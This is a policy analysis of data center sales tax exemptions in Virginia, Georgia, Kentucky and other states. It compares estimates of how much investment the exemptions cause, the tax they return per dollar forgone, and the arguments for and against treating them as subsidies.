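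Georgia gave up $474.2 million in state tax that fiscal year. The table shows what each job would cost at different shares.

| But-for share | Jobs caused | Revenue forgone per job caused | Tax actually lost per job caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30,439 | $15,600 | $1,600 |
| 30% | 10,146 | $46,700 | $32,700 |
| 10% | 3,382 | $140,200 | $126,200 |

Revenue forgone overstates the state's loss because it includes tax on companies that would have gone elsewhere without the exemption, which Georgia would never have collected. The last column is lower because it counts only tax on companies that would have come anyway. When a smaller share is due to the exemption, it causes fewer jobs and the state loses more tax that it could have collected. Lowering the share from 90% to 30% triples the revenue forgone per job but multiplies the tax actually lost per job by 21.

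Virginia and Georgia created their tax exemptions to attract data centers, so it is fair to ask whether they did. *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* (National Taxpayers Union, 2026) argues that the exemptions are ordinary tax treatment. If that is right, they can be good policy even if they attract no data centers.

### Where Virginia's 90% comes from

For JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), researchers at the University of Virginia estimated that the exemption had saved data centers about $400 million from fiscal 2010 to 2017, which they calculated was 21% of the companies' operating costs over 20 years. They then applied a scale that the economist Timothy Bartik had developed from incentives across the country, which attributes a larger share of activity to an incentive when it is larger relative to operating costs. On that scale, the exemption accounted for "up to 90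 percent" of the activity.

JLARC cautioned that nobody can verify why executives choose a site, and that the method leaves out other reasons. JLARC still used the full 90% to calculate how many jobs the exemption had created.

The result also depends on comparing the tax savings with operating costs. If the $400 million in savings was 21% of those costs, they came to about $1.9 billion. But the companies had invested about $11.6 billion by fiscal 2017, so the comparison seems to leave out most of their spending. JLARC also calculated that the exemption cost the state $33 per $1,000 of capital investment, compared with $24 for the average Virginia incentive. That difference is too small to make a share of 90% seem likely.

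Bartik's estimates for business incentives in general are much lower. A 2018 study by his employer, the Upjohn Institute, found that in 75% to 98% of cases, a company that received an incentive would have made the same choice without it, as reported by the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). The but-for share is therefore between 2% and 25%.

Two later state reports took the 90% figure from JLARC, so neither is independent evidence for it. In the first review of its exemption, in 2022, the State of Georgia adopted the figure and called JLARC's study "highly rigorous." In January 2026 the Virginia Department of Taxation used the figure to estimate what the state would lose without the exemption, but dropped the words "up to." The department added that a more recent JLARC analysis had used a share as high as 100%.

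### How Georgia arrived at 30%

By 2025, Justice and Shepherd could get information from Georgia's revenue department on 34 data centers that had used the exemption or applied for it. They also had a commercial database of existing and planned data centers in all 50 states.

The analysis used a fixed effects regression, which follows places over time so that permanent differences between them, such as climate, do not distort the result. The model also accounts for changes in electricity rates, wages and the supply of workers. It estimates how much data center employment there would have been without the exemption, and attributes the rest of the actual employment to it.

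The researchers estimated most data center employment from building size and published no margin of error, so the true share could be well above or below 30%. The controls they list leave out how quickly a utility can connect a new site. If states tend to adopt exemptions just as their markets start to grow quickly, the model could overstate the exemption's effect by including growth that had other causes.

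| Estimate | But-for share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| JLARC, 2019 | Up to 90% | Tax savings compared with operating costs, using Bartik's scale |
| Georgia, 2022 | 90% | Adopted from JLARC |
| Georgia, 2025 | 30% | Regression using national data on data centers |
| Virginia Department of Taxation, 2026 | 90% | Adopted from JLARC |
| Upjohn Institute, 2018 | 2% to 25% | Business incentives in general |

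The 30% estimate has better support than the 90% estimate because it uses data on where companies built, and it is closer to the results of the general research. However, the lower figure does not show that Georgia's exemption became less effective, since nobody had measured the earlier share.

Justice and Shepherd think exemptions may lose some of their effect as more states offer them and as markets like Atlanta develop their own suppliers and skilled workers. They also worry, as some did in Virginia's budget dispute, that repeal could deter companies from making long-term plans in a state.

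### JLARC's 84 jobs per $1 million

JLARC's *Economic Development Incentives 2024* (2024) reported that Virginia's exemption adds 84 jobs for every $1 million the state spends on it, compared with 58 for the average Virginia incentive. The Cardinal News column *A state study found that data center tax break was Virginia's 2nd* (2026) argued that such results make the exemption look like a good investment. According to the column, the exemption produces $6.1 million in personal income per $1 million spent, more than any category except grants.

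The table in which JLARC reported the 84 jobs does not state the but-for share behind them. JLARC's equivalent figure in 2019, 155 jobs, expressly assumed 90%. If the newer figure does too, a share of 30% would reduce it to about 28:

84 × (30% ÷ 90%) = 28

If JLARC assumed 100%, the result would be about 25. Both figures are approximate because the projects that depend on the exemption may employ more or fewer people than the others.

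At 28 jobs, the exemption would do less than half as well as the average incentive and would need a share of about 62% to match it. The personal income figure would fall from $6.1 million to about $2 million, roughly the same as the best of the other categories after grants.

The comparison with grants is also uneven, because JLARC's *Economic Development Incentives 2025* (2025) assumes that most of the jobs and investment at companies receiving grants would have come anyway. If it assumed the same about data centers, the exemption would lose much of its apparent advantage over other incentives.

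### What companies look for in a site

According to Justice and Shepherd, companies usually consider tax breaks late in their search for a data center site. Before that, they rule out places prone to hurricanes, floods or earthquakes, and look for fiber-optic lines, roads and water. The cost and availability of electricity matter most. By the time a company compares tax breaks, it has a short list of sites that could all work.

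A tax break can still decide the outcome at that stage. In 2019, every industry representative JLARC interviewed said the exemption had been the deciding factor between sites with similar costs. Industry experts told George Mason University researchers (2022) that many developers would stop considering Virginia without it. Both groups have an interest in keeping the exemption, but their account is consistent with how companies choose sites.

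Mecklenburg County, in southern Virginia, competed for an Apple data center in the late 2000s, and Virginia created its first data center tax exemption to help. North Carolina then passed a tax break worth an estimated $300 million to Apple over three decades and won the project. Mecklenburg later attracted Microsoft, but JLARC found that the main reason was that the county already had a suitable site when the company was looking.

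How much a tax break affects where a data center is built depends on the type of data center. A cloud computing center that needs to be close to its customers has few alternative locations, so a tax break may change little. A data center for training AI models can be far from customers, so the company has more states to choose from.

Northern Virginia's advantages also predate its tax break. Internet companies began connecting their networks there in the 1990s, and the fiber lines they built attracted others. In 2019, JLARC questioned whether the state needed such a large exemption for an industry already well established in the region, and recommended studying whether a smaller one would be enough.

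### Why scarce power may weaken tax breaks

As power has become harder to get, connecting to the grid quickly has probably become more important than taxes for some projects. Tax Foundation (2025) modeled a $1 billion data center that earns $33 million a year before income tax. If two-thirds of the cost is equipment, a 6% sales tax on that equipment comes to $40 million, or about 15 months of those earnings. A company that could open 15 months sooner in a state without an exemption might therefore do just as well there, at least until it had to pay sales tax on replacement servers.

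The price of power can also outweigh the tax. Suppose a 100 MW data center buys $1 billion of servers every five years. An exemption from a 6% tax on them would save it an average of $12 million a year. The site uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year at full load, so electricity priced 1.4 cents lower per kilowatt-hour would save it the same amount.

But AI may also make tax breaks more important because its processors are expensive, so a company may save much more sales tax per megawatt. If the 100 MW site held $3 billion of servers, electricity would have to be 4.1 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper to offset the sales tax. A power shortage lowers the but-for share (the share of projects that would not have been built there without the tax break) most where only a few places can connect a data center quickly. If several states can connect one equally fast, taxes could still decide between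 them.

### Whether repeal adds 7% to costs

Collins (2026) reported in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* that repeals could increase data center costs by "upwards of 7%." The accuracy of this estimate depends on which costs are counted, because the exemptions never covered some expenses, such as land.

| Cost | Calculation | Increase without an exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment in Washington State | 6.5% state tax + 2.1% average local tax | 8.6% |
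| Exempt equipment and software in Virginia, fiscal 2025 | $1,941 million ÷ $33,177 million | 5.9% |
| All investment by the same companies in Virginia | $1,941 million ÷ $48,569 million | 4.0% |
| A typical new building in Virginia | $9 million to $15.5 million on $250 million to $325 million | About 3.6% to 4.8% |

The 7% figure is therefore reasonable for equipment in many states, but too high for the total cost of most projects. If two-thirds of a project's cost is taxable, the combined tax rate would have to be 10.5% to add 7% to the total, but the highest combined rate in Virginia is 7%.

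The increase is also smaller in states that had waived only part of the tax, as Ohio generally did in recent agreements, or that now tax only replacement servers, as Washington does.

An extra 4% is a small part of a data center's cost, but it would add $40 million to a $1 billion project. A developer could choose between two similar sites based on that difference, but avoiding the extra cost is unlikely to make up for a long wait for electricity.

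### What happened when states changed their tax breaks

Investment in Virginia rose after the state extended its exemption to colocation tenants, and again after it moved the expiration date to 2035. JLARC called this evidence "only suggestive," because cloud computing was growing at the same time. The pattern among colocation centers may also reflect how JLARC measured investment by type of data center. It used figures from companies' agreements with the state, which could include colocation centers only after they qualified for the exemption.

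JLARC noted in 2024 that California and northern New Jersey were the only major US data center markets without an exemption, and that both were small for places so close to so many customers. That suggests exemptions matter. But land and electricity are also expensive in California, so the lack of an exemption is not the only possible reason its market is small.

Growth after a state creates a tax break does not by itself show that the tax break worked. In *Data Center Equipment* (2016), Washington State's legislative auditors recommended keeping the state's exemption because data centers had increased rural property values, as legislators intended. Some of that increase might have happened without the exemption.

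Washington's new tax on replacement servers may not provide a clear test either. Microsoft has received more than 65% of the savings from the state's exemption since 2018, according to ProPublica, so a fall in investment may reflect Microsoft's plans more than a general response to the tax. Existing data centers are also hard to move, so the tax could discourage new ones without causing existing ones to close.

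Florida may offer a better comparison. Since August 2025 it has limited its tax exemption to data centers whose computing equipment can use at least 100 MW. Projects just below and just above that size face similar electricity prices and land costs, so a drop in the number of smaller projects would be good evidence that the exemption matters. The evidence would be weaker if companies enlarged their projects to qualify.

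In early December 2026, it was too soon to judge the effects of the withdrawals in Ohio, Illinois and Arizona. Ohio's pause was six months old and the other two were five months old. Data centers take longer than that to build, and companies choose their sites before construction starts. New construction in these states could also come from companies that still have exemptions, including any that secured one in Illinois or Arizona just before the deadline. The most useful evidence will be how many companies without an exemption choose these states, compared with how many choose states that have similar access to power and kept their tax breaks.

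Companies' statements about taxes are also hard to interpret. Microsoft announced in January that it would stop seeking local tax breaks, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. This suggests that it did not need them to build. But two months later it joined other companies in asking Ohio legislators to keep the state's sales tax exemption. Microsoft may consider sales tax more important than local taxes, or it may want to keep a valuable tax break that does not affect where it builds.

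The results from 2026 may also understate how many data centers a state would lose if it alone withdrew its tax break. Several states withdrew theirs within months of each other, so a company that wanted to avoid sales tax had fewer places to build than if only Ohio had changed its policy.

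## Whether the tax revenue repays the exemption

A sales tax exemption costs the state money when a data center buys servers, but the local county can tax the building and the servers as property every year. Christopher Kimm, an executive at the data center operator Equinix, called this "effectively a tax sourcing question" in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data centers promise tax gains for Georgia. But are they delivering?* (2026), because revenue moves from the state's sales tax to local property tax. This is true only if the data center came because of the exemption. If the company would have built in the county anyway, the county would have collected the same property tax without the state giving up sales tax.

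### Loudoun County's gain

Data centers paid Loudoun County, Virginia, $733 million in property tax in 2024, a third of the county's total, according to *How do data centers benefit the state's economy?*, a handout for Minnesota legislators. In July 2026 the National Taxpayers Union said the industry contributed almost 45% of county revenue while using 3% of the county's land. The two shares may be of different revenue totals, so they do not show how fast the contribution is growing.

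Loudoun gives up its 1% local sales tax on the same servers, but that is only $10 million on $1 billion of equipment. Data centers also need far fewer public services than most businesses. Some Northern Virginia counties have used data center tax revenue to lower property tax rates for residents.

Most places gain less. In 2024 JLARC found that, in five localities with relatively mature data center markets, the industry supplied from less than 1% to 31% of each locality's revenue. The share depends on how many data centers a locality has and how heavily it taxes computer equipment. Some localities have cut that tax sharply to attract the industry.

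A county that relies on taxing servers needs companies to keep replacing them, because servers lose value quickly. Lynn McKee, who directs Georgia State University's commercial real estate program, said nobody knows what a data center built to today's standards will be worth in five or ten years.

### What Georgia's localities gain and lose

Georgia's exemption covers local sales tax as well as the state's. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' 2025 review asked whether local governments make up the loss through property tax or give that away too. Its researchers combined four projects in metro Atlanta into one "representative" complex of three buildings, worth $2.28 billion. Servers and other equipment make up $1.81 billion of that. Georgia taxes 40% of a property's market value, and the average local rate was 3.68%:

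$2.28 billion × 40% × 3.68% = $33.6 million a year

Local governments waived $5.9 million of this and collected about $27.8 million.

Assuming local sales taxes add 3%, the exemption costs local governments about $54 million each time the company fills the complex with equipment, or roughly two years of property tax. If the company replaces everything after five years, it will have paid up to $139 million in property tax by then, though probably less because the equipment loses value. Local governments therefore gain revenue if the company would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The state gives up another $72 million at its 4% rate and gets none of the local property tax.

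The return varies a great deal from project to project. Fulton County's development authority gave a Microsoft project in Union City a $75 million tax break and still expects local governments to collect $198 million from the project. In Fayette County, a campus that the developer QTS is building pays $1.2 million a year, up from $36,000 in 2021. The head of the county's development authority does not expect residents to notice the benefit until 2027 or 2028.

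The gain also depends on how the county values the property. Fulton County values another QTS campus, which company officials have called a multibillion-dollar investment, at about $223 million. That figure may leave out the servers. Julian Bene, a former board member of Atlanta's development authority, says appraisers ignore the values developers give when they ask for tax breaks. The county's chief appraiser says its assessments meet state standards.

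### What the state reviews count

Only a few states have calculated their returns. According to Good Jobs First, as reported by beSpacific, those states lose a net 52 to 70 cents on each dollar of sales tax they waive for data centers. The 52 cents matches JLARC's 2024 study, which found that Virginia got back 48 cents in state tax for each dollar waived. The 70 cents most likely comes from the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' 2022 review, whose projections work out to a return of about 30 cents in most years.

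Other calculations range from 9 cents to $2.10. Much of the variation comes from whether they include local taxes and what share of the investment they attribute to the exemption.

| Calculation | Tax returned per $1 forgone | Taxes counted | But-for share |
|---|---|---|---|
| JLARC, 2019 | 72 cents | State | Up to 90% |
| Georgia, 2022 | About 30 cents | State | 90% |
| JLARC, 2024 | 48 cents | State | Not stated with the result |
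| Ohio Chamber of Commerce, 2025 | $2.10 | State and local | No reduction |
| Georgia, 2025 | 9 cents | State | 30% |
| Virginia Department of Taxation, January 2026 | About $1.70 | State and local | No reduction |
| JLARC, November 2026 | 22 cents | State | Not reported |

VACo, the association of Virginia's counties, reported the 72-cent figure. JLARC staff gave the 22-cent estimate to Virginia's tax policy subcommittee on November 9, 2026, according to Potomac Local News. The Ohio figure comes from a study for the state's Chamber of Commerce, summarized in Georgia's 2025 review. The study compares all the tax that data centers generated from 2017 to 2024, about $5.2 billion, with about $2.5 billion in tax breaks. It therefore counts every data center in the state as a result of the tax breaks.

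Georgia's return fell from about 30 cents per dollar of forgone revenue to 9 cents, mainly because the estimated share of data center activity caused by the exemption fell from 90% in 2022 to 30%. In fiscal 2025 the state gave up $474.2 million and got back $41.5 million in tax on the construction and operations attributed to the exemption. At the 2022 share, it would have got back $124.6 million, or 26 cents per dollar. The earlier review's forecast for 2025 was also far too low, at only $50 million in forgone revenue.

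The Virginia Department of Taxation calculated a return of more than a dollar for each dollar of tax forgone by including local taxes. It compared the $3.23 billion that companies saved in fiscal 2024 and 2025 with $5.35 billion in revenue over overlapping five-year periods. The revenue figures, which legislators also heard in August, are largely projections through 2029. About two-thirds of the revenue goes to local governments. If the state bore 74% of the exemption's cost, as it did in fiscal 2023, it would get back about 72 cents for each dollar it gave up, while local governments would get back more than $4.

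The department's total is also probably too high. The department estimated five years of revenue from everyone working at the data centers in 2024, then did the same for 2025. Someone who worked there in both years appears in both estimates, so the total seems to count four years of that person's taxes twice.

JLARC's estimate of the revenue Virginia recovers per dollar of exempted tax has fallen from 72 cents to 48 and then 22. Changes in method and the rising cost of equipment may each account for some of the drop. The state gets most of its data center revenue from taxes on workers' income and spending. In fiscal 2025, companies' exempt purchases rose 53% while their employment rose 18%, so the state gave up more tax for each worker.

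### Why a return below a dollar can still pay

An exemption that returns 48 cents in other taxes for each dollar forgone loses the state 52 cents, as Good Jobs First's wording suggests, only if the state could have collected the whole dollar. If every data center in the state came because of the exemption, the state would lose nothing and would gain the 48 cents.

A more useful test compares the sales tax the state could have collected from companies that would have come anyway with the other taxes it gains from those the exemption attracted. The two are equal when the but-for share is:

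revenue forgone ÷ (revenue forgone + other tax from all data centers)

An exemption raises revenue if its but-for share is higher than this and loses revenue if it is lower.

| Government | Revenue forgone | Other tax from all data centers | But-for share needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, state only, fiscal 2025 | $474 million | $138 million | 77% |
| Virginia, state only | About $2.4 billion | $1.7 billion | 58% |
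| Virginia, local and regional | About $0.9 billion | $3.6 billion | 19% |
| Virginia, all levels | $3.2 billion | $5.3 billion | 38% |

The Virginia rows use the tax department's figures for 2024 and 2025, so they probably make the exemption look better than it is. They also leave out local tax breaks and the cost of public services.

At its estimated share of 30%, Georgia loses about $290 million a year, less than the $433 million its review reports. If Virginia's share were also 30%, the state would lose about $1.1 billion on the two years of purchases, while local governments would gain about $500 million. Counties without data centers would share the state's loss and get none of the property tax. At a share of 90%, every government in the table would gain.

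Georgia's review also reports a much higher return of $2.86 for each dollar forgone, but this measures the addition to the state's economy, most of which never reaches the treasury. The first summary of the review, released on December 24, 2025, attributed every data center job in Georgia to the exemption. The state auditor corrected it three weeks later, cutting the estimated jobs and economic gains by more than two-thirds, according to GPB's *Error in state auditors' data center review inflated job production* (2026).

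The review also estimated that spending the $474 million on schools, health care and other services instead would have supported about 10,400 jobs, slightly more than the 10,146 it attributes to the exemption. But if 30% of the data centers had gone elsewhere, the state would have had only about $332 million to spend, enough for roughly 7,300 jobs.

### How the exemption compares with Virginia's other incentives

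By JLARC's measures, Virginia's exemption does about as well as the state's other business incentives or better. The exemption returned 48 cents per dollar in 2024, compared with 41 cents for the average incentive, according to *Wiki/Primary documents*, an online summary of the study. Each $1 million spent on the exemption added $10 million to the state's economy, compared with $9 million for the average incentive. Cardinal News noted that the exemption produced more than four times as many jobs per dollar as the state's other tax exemptions.

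This comparison can help legislators choose which incentive to cut first, but it does not show that any of them pays for itself. It also depends on the but-for share. If the 48 cents assumes a share of 90%, a share of 30% would lower it to 16 cents, far below the average. The exemption cost the state $683 million in fiscal 2023, while the next-largest incentive cost $74 million, so even an average return can mean a much bigger loss.

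### The case that exempting equipment is normal

The National Taxpayers Union argues that states should not count the exemption as lost revenue. In its view, a sales tax should fall on what people buy for their own use, not on what businesses buy for production, such as servers. If a cloud company pays tax on its servers and passes the cost on to a grocery chain, shoppers pay it through higher prices. They may then pay sales tax on those prices, so the state taxes the same product twice, which economists call "tax pyramiding." In a state that exempts groceries, the tax on servers adds a hidden tax to food.

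Taxing equipment can also drive away investment, because a company can avoid a tax on servers by building in another state. It can't avoid a tax on final sales this way, since that tax applies where the customer lives. Data centers have more reason than factories to avoid equipment taxes, because servers need replacing every few years while factory machinery can last for decades.

The union argues that data center exemptions are seen as favors because of how they began. States had long exempted factory machinery, but their definitions did not cover servers. From the late 2000s, states extended the exemption to data centers but required investment and jobs in return, which made ordinary tax treatment look like an incentive. Of the 45 states with a sales tax, 41 exempt manufacturing machinery automatically, while only New York and West Virginia do so for all data centers. Texas's exemption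 for manufacturers costs $11.5 billion a year, far more than its data center exemption, and the union says the manufacturing exemption faces no opposition.

One objection is that many data center services, such as free search engines, aren't subject to sales tax either, so taxing the servers may be the state's only way to collect any tax on those services. The union estimates that free services are only about 15% of what data centers produce, though it admits the figure is imprecise. It argues that taxing all servers is too broad a way to tax free services.

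However, the union mainly compares servers to factory machinery. If exempting business equipment were normal, states would also exempt the computers that other businesses buy. Georgia exempts them only for high-technology companies that buy more than $15 million a year, according to the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' review of the state's computer equipment exemption. Virginia's data center exemption covers a bank's servers in a qualifying colocation center but not in the bank's own building. In Texas, even a data center must have at least 100,000 square feet and a single tenant, and invest $200 million, to qualify.

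These limits favor large data centers over businesses that run their own servers, so "subsidy" is a reasonable word for the advantage. The union would prefer an automatic exemption for every data center, but that would still leave out the accounting firm. Its argument better supports exempting all business computers, which would cost states more. The union is right, though, that a state that taxes servers but not factory machinery treats data centers worse than manufacturers.

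### Kentucky's exemption and its school tax

Kentucky created its exemption in 2024 for data centers in Jefferson County, which includes Louisville, and extended it statewide in 2025. Governor Andy Beshear let the expansion become law without his signature, according to WDRB. Companies can avoid sales tax on equipment for up to 50 years, but they still pay a 6% sales tax on electricity, and most school districts add a 3% utility tax.

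Mark Sommer, a tax attorney, told Leddy (2026), in *States diverge on data center tax incentives*, that a 650 MW data center could more than double per-student funding in one of the state's smallest districts. If the site runs at 90% of capacity, it uses:

650 MW × 90% × 8,760 hours = 5.12 million megawatt-hours a year

| Price per kilowatt-hour | Electricity bill | School tax (3%) | State sales tax (6%) |
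|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | $256 million | $7.7 million | $15.4 million |
| 8 cents | $410 million | $12.3 million | $24.6 million |

Each extra cent in the price of electricity brings the school district about $1.5 million a year.

The state could still lose more than the schools gain. If the site held $1 billion of servers per 100 MW and replaced them every five years, the exemption would save the company an average of $78 million a year. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the two electricity taxes would recover about $37 million of that, less than half. If the company would have come without the exemption, Kentucky could have collected all three taxes.

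The schools may not get the money either. Sommer has also argued that data centers could qualify as manufacturers because they "process" data (Niemeyer, 2026, *Some KY schools and local governments eye a data center tax windfall*). Kentucky exempts manufacturers' energy from the school tax and their machinery from local property tax. Jason Bailey of the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, a progressive research group, fears that courts will accept the argument after towns have approved projects to get the revenue. His group also warns that a county can remove a data center from the property tax rolls by using industrial revenue bonds to buy the site and lease it back to the developer.

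Kentucky has waived the school tax for a similar industry before. In 2021 it exempted qualifying cryptocurrency mines from both electricity taxes, and the exemption cost nearly $24 million over four years, according to *Questions Grow About Who Will Pay the Cost for Big Data Centers* (Martin, 2026). The school districts in Louisville and Lexington do not levy the school tax, so a data center of about 400 MW planned for Louisville would not pay it.

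No company had applied for the exemption by August 2026, according to WEKU's *KY General Assembly could revisit tax breaks for data centers* (2026). Bailey's group estimated that four projects alone could cost the state between $1.1 billion and $2.2 billion, before they replaced any equipment. State Senator Robby Mills, a Republican, suggested cutting the exemption from 50 years to 10. He questioned whether companies needed it, because they now care so much about opening quickly. Beshear, a Democrat, said he would support rolling back the exemption. The next legislative session begins on January 5, 2027.

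### What a legislature would need to know

To judge its own exemption, a legislature would need at least the following information:

- How much tax companies avoid each year, with state and local losses listed separately. Fourteen states do not publish even a total.
- How much other tax data centers pay to each level of government, after local tax breaks and based on actual property assessments.
- How much of the investment would have come anyway, with a range instead of a single figure.
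- How much companies expect to spend on replacement equipment, and how quickly its taxable value will fall.
- Which other exemptions data centers might claim, such as those for manufacturers in Kentucky.

In AutoInformed's *Data center tax abatements threaten state budgets and you*, Good Jobs First recommends that states pause new subsidies, review every tax break data centers receive, and set caps and end dates. A cap would limit the loss if the estimates were wrong. Kentucky has an unusual opportunity to collect this information from the start by requiring companies to report it before the state approves its first exemption.
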